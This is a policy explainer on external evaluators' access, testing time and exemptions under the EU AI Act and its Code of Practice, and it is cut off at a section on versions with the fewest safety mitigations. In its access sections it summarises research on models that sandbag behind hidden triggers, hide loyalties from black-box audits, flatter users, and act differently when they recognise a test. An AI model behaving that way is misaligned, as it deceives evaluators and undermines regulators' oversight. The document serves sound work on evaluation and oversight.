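# Model access, testing time and publication rights for external evaluators under EU AI rules

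## What the rules are and when they call for external evaluators

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems with particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and places extra duties on the companies that provide the most capable of them. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how a company can meet those duties.

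Of the Code of Practice's three chapters, only the Safety and Security chapter deals with external evaluators, and "the Code" below means that chapter. An external evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model without depending on its provider or taking instructions from it. Companies that have signed the Code (signatories) promise external evaluators particular versions of the model, a certain depth of access, time for testing, and some freedom to publish.

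The Act binds every company that places such a model on the EU market, whereas the Code is not legally binding. Much of the confusion about what an evaluator can demand comes from conflating the two.

### Which models count, and what an evaluation is

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before release. The Act calls a smaller group of these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", shortened here to "systemic-risk models". The European Commission explains systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

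*EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

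The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. Their statement, published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from mid-2025. They also warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. If that happens, demand for qualified outside testers will also grow, in a field that the drafters of the first version already called immature.

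A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and setting allow it to do, or what effects it has. The methods range from sets of questions with known answers to red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

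Signatories must examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The commitment to external evaluation applies to each risk separately. A company may therefore need one organisation to evaluate biological risks and another to evaluate cyberattack risks. An external report on one of the four risks, however good, does not meet the commitment for the other three.

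### What Article 55 requires and what the Code adds

*Article 55* of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

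None of the four duties mentions external evaluators. The Act mentions external testing only in its preamble, where *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but creates no duty, and this one treats internal testing as an equal alternative. When the first draft of the Code proposed independent testing before release, The Decoder pointed out in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* that the Act did not provide for such audits.

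The final Code makes external evaluation the default. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories ensure that qualified external evaluators test the model in addition to the company's own teams, unless one of two exemptions applies. Under Measure 3.5, they also give external evaluators free access to the model once it is on the market.

The Code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet the ones they already have, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on it. Article 55 allows a provider to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that this Code is adequate for that purpose. Signing is therefore one way to show compliance, but not the only one, and it may not be sufficient. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code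 of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) states in its preamble that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A company that does not sign the Code must show what Article 55 calls "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the company reports its measures to the AI Office and explains how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. The AI Office may also make more requests for information and for access to run its own evaluations, because it knows less about how the company works.

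The Code is a benchmark even for companies that have refused to sign it. But a non-signatory could still argue that good internal testing meets Article 55, and the wording of the recital would support that argument. The Commission would have to respond based on how strong the internal tests were and whether a company can credibly judge that kind of risk alone. Signatories give up this argument for as long as they remain signed up, but the Commission confirms that they may withdraw at any time. Evaluators therefore have good reason to put access, time and publication terms into a contract instead of relying on the Code.

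The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha, LINAGORA and Pleias. xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but it has the same commitments on external evaluators as the full signatories.

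The best-known refusal to sign is Meta's, which the company announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after publication, as Khayat recounts in *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either.

The Commission's list names only signatories that agree to be published, so a missing name is weaker evidence of refusal than an announcement like Meta's. A listed company may also not have signed this chapter, which is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model and may well be irrelevant to a small firm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably signed all three chapters, since the Commission singles out xAI as the partial case and the drafters had these companies' models in mind. Anyone who needs certainty about a company can ask it or the AI Office.

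### Three routes to a model

An outsider can get access to a systemic-risk model by three routes. Two come from the Code and apply only to signatories, while the third comes from Article 92 of the Act and applies to every provider.

| Route | What triggers it | Who picks the evaluator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | The full risk assessment that a signatory carries out before placing a model on the EU market, and repeats in some cases afterwards | The signatory, which explains its choice to the AI Office | The Code, Appendix 3.5 |
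| Post-release access | The model is on the market | The signatory, from applicants, using criteria that it has published | The Code, Measure 3.5 |
| Evaluation by the Commission | Information from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel | The Commission, which tests the model itself or appoints independent experts | The Act, Article 92 |

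On both routes under the Code, the company chooses who tests its model. As a check on this, the Code defines independence and requires the company to explain or publish its reasons for the choice. Someone other than the company chooses the tester only under Article 92.

External evaluation first falls due before release, but it can fall due again. The Code ties it to the full risk assessment, which a signatory repeats when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident or by new tools that extend what the model can do. For its most capable models on the market, the signatory also updates its report to the AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions, and carries out a new full assessment for each update. It need not redo parts of the earlier work that still hold. An evaluator who tested a model in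 January may therefore have grounds to expect a request to test it again in July, though the signatory can argue that the January results remain valid.

The two routes under the Code also suit different kinds of evaluator. Pre-release evaluators are commissioned to test a model that the public has not seen, and their results can still change the decision to release it. After release, evaluators can apply for free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the matching version with the fewest safety measures. A university group with a new test and no contract with any company would apply for post-release access.

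### When a signatory can go without

Two exemptions allow a signatory to release a model without external evaluation. The first depends on how the model compares with an older one, and the second applies when the signatory has looked for evaluators and found none.

**A similarly safe or safer model.** The signatory compares the new model with a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2 of the Code, the new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets all three of these conditions:

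1. Having identified the model's risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any way for the harm to come about that differs materially from those of the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for capabilities specific to the risk. The signatory may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
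3. The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk in a material way, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The reference model must also either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed the full risk assessment. In the second case, the AI Office must also have its Model Report, the document on a model's risks and safeguards that signatories submit at release. The signatory must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Where information is limited or measurements are noisy, the signatory must leave a wide enough safety margin.

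Suppose a company's flagship model went through the full assessment in March, and in June the company wants to release a smaller, cheaper model. The small model scores lower than the flagship on general benchmarks and on biology, but higher on a test of hacking skill. If the other conditions hold, the company can skip external evaluation for biological risk. It still needs external evaluation for cyberattack risk unless it can show that the difference in hacking scores is minor and leaves that risk materially unchanged.

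The exemption makes most sense for smaller versions of a tested model and for modest updates. A new flagship that beats its predecessor on every benchmark should not qualify. The weak point is that models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if no outsider ever evaluated them. This matters less each year, because few new frontier models will score at or below a model of that age.

The Code has no express rule on whether exemptions can form a chain, in which model B skips external evaluation because it resembles model A, and model C then skips it because it resembles model B, with a small increase in capability each time. The better reading seems to be that they cannot. A reference model from after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 elsewhere refers to "previously exempted" parts of that same assessment, which implies that model B has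 not completed it. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or to carry out everything it had skipped, including external evaluation.

The signatory makes all these judgments itself and justifies them in the Model Report. In an open letter of November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained more generally that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The complaint has force here. The AI Office can easily check the benchmark scores if it asks for them, but the absence of any "known differences" is much harder to check, since it depends on what the company knows and how hard it looked.

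A signatory may also proceed without an external evaluator if it searched early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified, but still failed to appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It separately gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period. A company that opens its call three weeks before launch would struggle to describe its search as early, because a successful applicant would have no time left for testing.

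An evaluator is qualified if it has expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security, and if it agrees to protect commercial secrets when the work requires access to them. A company that sets a very high bar for security will find fewer candidates, so its search is more likely to fail. If a qualified evaluator declines because the company offers too little access or wants control over publication, the company has literally failed to appoint one. But the exemption is meant for cases in which evaluators are scarce, and the Code directs readers to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. An evaluator that declines for these reasons would benefit from keeping a written record of what the company offered and why it was not enough.

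A signatory that fails to find an external evaluator must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. That decision already includes a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Without outside testers the margin should be wider, so a model with an already weak case for release may no longer pass. The Code doesn't specify how much wider, but a reviewer can at least look for the adjustment in the Model Report. If the conclusion reads just as it would have with an external evaluation, the company probably didn't make one.

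Only the exemption for similarly safe or safer models carries over to post-release access. A signatory that found no evaluator before release must still give external evaluators access to the model afterwards, and an organisation that missed the original call can apply then.

Smaller companies get no separate exemption, but small and medium-sized enterprises and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may contact the AI Office for help with both kinds of access. The office "may provide support or resources" but is not required to.

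### How the wording changed during drafting

The promises on access, time and publication became more specific but narrower in scope between the first draft of November 2024 and the final text.

The first draft would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by The Decoder, and named the AI Office as one possible tester. Evaluators were to have enough time, access and computing budget for rigorous work, but the draft set no figures for these. After release, independent researchers were to get sufficient access and assurances against retaliation. The draft set no deadline for publication. It also left open how the depth of access and the testing time should vary with the risk, and when legal protection for researchers was appropriate.

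The third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Oliver et al., March 2025) included a separate commitment on external assessment. Before releasing a model, signatories would have to obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. After release, they would have to support exploratory external assessments.

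The final Code drops that commitment and moves its content into an appendix on model evaluations and the measure on monitoring after release. Signatories now promise external model evaluations, whereas the third draft had them promise external assessments of systemic risk. An external risk assessor could have examined the company's evidence and safeguards and checked whether its reasoning was sound. The first draft expressly mentioned such a review of the evidence. Under the final Code, an external evaluator tests the model, and nothing in Appendix 3.5 entitles the evaluator to give an opinion on whether the company should release it.

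In exchange, the final text gives evaluators details that the first draft lacked. It lists kinds of technical access, including access to the model's internal activations, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period. For post-release access, signatories may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The appendix on pre-release evaluation contains no such limit.

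### What the defined words mean

Much of what a signatory owes an evaluator depends on a few recurring words, and the Code defines most of them in a glossary.

*Appropriate* means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. An evaluator who wants a particular kind of access therefore has to explain why the assessment requires it, and a provider cannot refuse required access merely because it is inconvenient.

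*Best practice* is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. Providers set this standard among themselves, so it can be low if they all do little. *State of the art* means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The preamble to the Code adds that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Following industry practice is therefore a weak defence on its own.

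In the Code, the items listed after *including* are the minimum that a term requires, not just examples as they often are in ordinary contracts. The effect is clearest in the clause on access, which gives evaluation teams adequate access "including, as appropriate," activations, other technical details and versions with few safety measures. Read together with the definition of *as appropriate*, this means the provider must give access to any of these items that is suitable and necessary for the assessment.

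*Model* generally covers every version that contributes to the risk: the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones. A company that has tested only its finished chatbot has not tested "the model" in this sense. In comparisons, however, "model" refers to a single version. A signatory that claims the exemption for similarly safe models must therefore compare one specific version with another, and cannot compare a heavily safeguarded version of the new model with a loose average of older ones.

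*Independent external* describes a person or organisation that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The definition does not specify whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. A single small contract probably does not, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one company is harder to consider independent of it. The AI Office has held a workshop on independence and evaluators' qualifications, and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

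The Code's glossary does not define *adequate*, the word evaluators depend on most. Signatories promise them adequate access, information, time and other resources before release, and adequate free access for an adequate number of evaluators afterwards. The examples in the text help a little, as does the instruction to read every measure in light of its purpose. The AI Office can also issue guidance, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories that, according to the Commission, is meant to keep the Code's application coherent. Until the Office or the taskforce settles the meaning, a provider and an evaluator who disagree about what is adequate will each have to argue from the risk and what it takes to test for it.

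## Choosing how much of the model evaluators can see

Appendix 3.4 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, commits companies to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model. As appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, logits or other raw outputs, chains-of-thought, other technical details, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Companies also commit to providing the model's specifications and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. Appendix 3.5 refers back to these commitments for external evaluators, so the same list is the starting point for them and for the company's own testers.

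### What each item lets an evaluator do

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The technical items on the list expose different parts of this process.

| Item | What it is | What an evaluator can do with it | Depth of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | The reasoning that a model writes out before its answer | Tell a refusal from a lack of ability, and look for remarks that a task seems to be a test | Black-box |
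| Logits | The raw scores for each possible next token, which convert into probabilities | Measure how likely an answer is, even if it never appears during testing | Grey-box |
| Activations | The numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text | Build detectors for internal signs of deception, or change the numbers and observe how behaviour changes | Grey-box if the view is limited, white-box if it is full |
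| Gradients | Measures of how a small change in the input or the model would change the output | Search for weaknesses automatically instead of by trial and error | White-box |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted the terms in the last column from security and software testing. Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 do not use them. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

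Researchers define these terms differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore leaves unclear what the evaluator will get, so it is safer for the contract to list the specific kinds of access.

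Appendix 3.4 does not list fine-tuning among the kinds of access, which is a notable gap. External evaluators can base a request for it on Appendices 3.2 and 3.3, which also apply to them. Appendix 3.2 gives fine-tuning as an example of how to bring out a model's full abilities, and Appendix 3.3 gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of how to stress-test safeguards.

The information on the list can matter as much as the technical access. The system prompt contains the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Without it, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model didn't answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because it was instructed not to. Details of the training data suggest which dangerous skills the model may have learned. Together with the test sets, they also help an evaluator check whether the model was trained on the test questions, which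 would inflate its scores.

A company's past test results show an evaluator what the company has already examined and what it has not. Companies can share these results in more or less detail. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance has some value, but METR would have needed to see the methods and data to judge the internal tests for itself. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques caught none of the models with a hidden loyalty until the auditors knew whom the models favoured.

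### A dangerous answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access can only ask the question repeatedly. The chance of never seeing the answer in *n* attempts is 0.999 to the power of *n*. After 100 attempts it is still about 90%, and after 1,000 it is about 37%. The evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer.

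Even then, the evaluator knows the rate only roughly, because three sightings in 3,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000.

An evaluator who can read the output probabilities can calculate how often the model would give that exact answer. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token, multiplied by the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the last token. The model can process the question and answer together in a single pass, so the evaluator doesn't need to run thousands of attempts.

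The advantage grows as the output becomes rarer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that an evaluator who draws *n* samples will almost always count zero occurrences of an output much rarer than one in *n*. That count cannot distinguish a chance of one in ten billion from a far smaller one.

The example has several limits:

- **One wording.** A model can give the same dangerous instructions in countless ways, so each exact wording may be very rare even if harmful answers are common. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this shortcut and warned that it may not reflect the real chance of useful instructions.
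- **A known answer.** The evaluator has to supply the answer in advance. This works for the name of a chemical but not for a method of attack that nobody has thought of.
- **Reasoning before the answer.** If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning. The evaluator still has to sample many chains of thought and average over them.
- **One phrasing of the question.** Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

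Rare harmful answers are a problem in practice. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models whose internals are open to researchers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To avoid so much sampling, the researchers adjusted each model's activations to create a less safe version, sampled from that version and corrected for the difference. An answer 50 times as likely in the altered version counts as one-fiftieth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Unlike the simple calculation, this method covers harmful answers in any wording, as long as an automated judge recognises them. It requires access to activations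 and to the probabilities from both versions, so an evaluator with black-box access cannot use it.

Probabilities also help an evaluator extrapolate from a small test to a large release. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. An evaluator who only records whether each answer was harmful has much less information to extrapolate from, particularly if no answer was harmful.

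### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort the possible kinds of access and information into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including chains-of-thought, a helpful-only version (one without training to refuse harmful requests), versions saved during training, and the option to turn off filters | System prompt and available tools, topics included in and excluded from training, statements about internal results, and details of safety filters | Minor updates and new models with low systemic risk |
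| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the responses of safety filters | Settings used in deployment and detailed descriptions of internal evaluation methods | Models with significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and safety filters, and fine-tuning with custom training objectives | Detailed breakdown of training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | Models with step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

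The paper treats AL1 as "best practice", AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative", the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate". It describes AL2 as clearly within reach of frontier companies today. It acknowledges that it relied on public information about current practice, and that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

The levels are useful as a shared vocabulary, but the claimed match with the Code is weak at both ends.

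AL1 includes neither fine-tuning nor output probabilities. Yet Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", which means working systematically to bring out everything a model can do. It does not let companies follow best practice instead. The techniques must minimise the risk that testers miss abilities or that the model deceives them. Tests must also match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, so an evaluation must include fine-tuning if customers will be able to fine-tune the model.

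It is therefore hard to argue that AL1 is sufficient for a new frontier model. Charnock and colleagues caution that following best practice does not guarantee compliance.

AL1 also has fewer uses than its proposed role suggests, because many minor updates will fall under the exemption for similarly safe models. Its remaining uses are for updates that narrowly miss the exemption, perhaps because one benchmark score rose, and for risks that a simple test can conclusively rule out. The Code's preamble supports lighter scrutiny in these cases because it calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

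Charnock and colleagues place white-box access beyond the state of the art because they knew of no external evaluators who had tried it on a closed commercial model. But Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists activations and gradients as access that evaluators should receive when appropriate, even if companies have rarely granted it. The Code also doesn't define the state of the art by what companies usually give outsiders. By May 2026, Anthropic was using white-box methods in safety tests of its own new models, which makes it harder to argue that these methods are too experimental for external evaluators.

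### What evaluators found with deeper access

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, external audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, as far as the public knew. They compared such an audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. Testers can try only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones they think of. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. The paper drew on existing research and did not compare auditors with and without deeper access. Later experiments have made that comparison, with mixed results.

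Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A dangerous model that sandbags can look safe enough to release. In the test, a red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, but two of these had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models.

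In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, vary its prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit for release, though Cedar was sandbagging by imitating a weaker model.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single correct example, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team also correctly identified one of the honest models, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagging model. It finished with correct verdicts on two of the five models.

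That is still a poor score, but the blue team ran out of time before trying the method on every model and test. Across the study, training on a single correct example of the test brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a jump in scores does not prove sandbagging. That matters less for measuring dangerous capabilities, because the higher score shows what the model can do whether or not it was sandbagging. The evidence here therefore best supports fine-tuning as a form of deeper access, even though Appendix 3.4 does not name it.

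Access to activations helped less. Deception detectors correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to the odd habits of honest models, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The experiment had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round. The red team had also trained its sandbagging models specifically to underperform, and a model that sandbags through its own reasoning might be easier or harder to catch.

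Black-box tools did better in a larger experiment. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best black-box tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and no white-box tool did as well. One white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models often admitted to faults they did not have.

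These results are a good reason not to assume that more access always leads to better findings, but they do not show that ordinary chat access is enough. The best tools needed a second AI model to generate many varied inputs, and control over the raw text that the model receives and continues, which ordinary chat does not offer. The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use good evidence that tools supplied, so a skilled human team might get more out of white-box tools. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

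Other research has found information inside models that their answers conceal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to admit that it knew the user's gender, but its activations contained strong signals of the correct gender. The authors say they picked the published examples for clarity. The method in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) alters a model's internals and often revealed substantial bias in its predictions, including where a black-box test had found little.

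### When a model recognises that it is in a test

The case for deeper access is strongest for deception. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title term for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability may sandbag or appear safer and more cooperative than it is. The Code's definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", so the duty in Appendix 3.2 to minimise deception covers this problem.

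Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that black-box tests can no longer deal with models that suspect they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages of the model's reasoning in which it speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Running this experiment requires editing the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access does not allow.

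Reading the reasoning is not enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases, while the internals showed signs of unwritten awareness in 6.5%. If those measurements are right, an evaluator who could see only the written reasoning would have missed most cases of awareness. But detectors of this kind can be wrong, as the false alarms in the sandbagging experiment showed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

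Apollo Research asks for the following as a minimum:

- the raw chain-of-thought
- fine-tuning access
- versions with reduced safety measures
- all relevant tools
- intermediate activations

If a company has a way to suppress evaluation awareness during its own tests, Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have an equivalent. More generally, it wants them to have the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

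Apollo Research has a stake in this, since it evaluates models for the leading companies and would use the access itself. Still, its request for equal access is well grounded in the Code, because the same clause governs access for internal and external teams. If a company's own staff needed activations to assess loss of control, the company would have to explain why external evaluators could assess the same risk without them.

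### When black-box tests are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, but also that it has advantages: the same tests work on models of any design, and the results reflect how the system really behaves. It also avoids some of the risks of deeper access, such as leaks. On this view, the evaluator should explain why a particular test needs more access.

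A black-box test can be enough to show that a model is dangerous. If a model with ordinary tools breaks into a realistic practice network, evaluators don't need to see its activations to confirm that it can. Negative results are harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill, refused the task, deliberately underperformed or received a poor prompt. Reading the chain-of-thought and testing a version without refusal training help evaluators distinguish between these explanations, and both are possible with black-box access.

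Some risks depend mainly on how people respond to the model's output. To assess harmful manipulation, researchers can measure how far people's beliefs change after they talk to the model. Participants see only the output, so access to gradients would add little to the main measurement. The same is true of a human uplift study on a biological task, if the researchers use a version of the model that does not refuse.

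For a minor update, an evaluator can often repeat the black-box tests used on the previous version and look for differences. This works if the previous evaluation was thorough and the changes in training give no reason to expect new abilities. If the previous evaluation was shallow, repeating its tests would miss the same things.

Deeper access also takes time and skill to use. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is less useful if evaluators have no time to study it. An evaluator with three weeks and no specialist in model internals may learn more from fine-tuning and a large sampling budget than from full access to activations.

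### Matching access to the risk and the test

The right access depends on what the evaluator is trying to establish.

| Question | Suitable test | Access to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model perform the dangerous task? | Realistic tasks with tools, or a human uplift study | Black-box access with the raw chain-of-thought, and a version with few safety measures |
| Is a low score the model's real limit? | Fine-tuning on a few correct examples, followed by a new test | Fine-tuning, test sets and past results |
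| How often does a rare harmful answer occur? | Probability estimates, with repeated sampling as a check | Logits, and activations if the answer has no fixed wording |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Editing the reasoning, and detecting or suppressing internal signs of awareness | An editable chain-of-thought and activations |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Attacks on the finished product and on its filters separately | The finished version, the responses of the filters, and fine-tuning where a misuser could do the same |

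A provider and an evaluator can agree on access in six steps:

1. **Write down the conclusion that each test is meant to support.** "The model cannot do this" usually requires deeper access than "the model can do this".
2. **Identify the likely misusers and the expected uses.** Appendix 3.2 requires the tests to match both, including the tools that customers will connect to the model.
3. **List the items that each test needs.** For each item, the evaluator explains why the test would not work with less.
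4. **Compare this with what the company's own team used.** An evaluator with employee-like access may be able to look this up, but others have to ask. If the company offers outsiders less, the evaluator should request a written reason.
5. **Look for a secure way to provide sensitive items.** Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which evaluators can run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. Appendix 3.4 tells signatories to consider the security risks of deeper access and take appropriate measures, so a general worry about theft is a weak reason to refuse outright.
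6. **Record the decision.** Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep justifications for the practices they rely on and show them to the AI Office on request. The evaluator should list the access it received and any conclusions that it could not reach without more.

Suppose a company plans to release a new flagship model that customers can fine-tune. To test cyberattack risk, the evaluator asks for realistic tools, fine-tuning access and a version of the model with few safety measures, because an attacker could use all three. To test for loss of control, it also asks for activations and a chain-of-thought it can edit, because it needs to know whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising a test. If the company refuses to provide activations, the evaluator can still report how the model behaved, but it should not conclude that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

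A reader of a finished evaluation can look for these signs that access was too shallow:

- The evaluators counted refusals as a lack of ability, or could not tell the two apart.
- The report treats an absence of harmful answers as proof that they cannot occur. If none appears in *n* attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, so 300 clean attempts rule out only rates above roughly 1%.
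- The model's reasoning mentioned a test, but nobody checked whether its behaviour would otherwise have been different.
- The evaluators saw only a summary of the reasoning.
- The model did much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and nobody used fine-tuning to find out why.
- The company's own team relied on a kind of access that the external evaluators did not have.
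- The report does not specify what access the evaluators had.

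## Providing versions with the fewest safety mitigations

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. Evaluators who test a model with these safety mitigations in place may miss abilities that an attacker could use after bypassing them. They therefore ask for a version with as few mitigations as possible.

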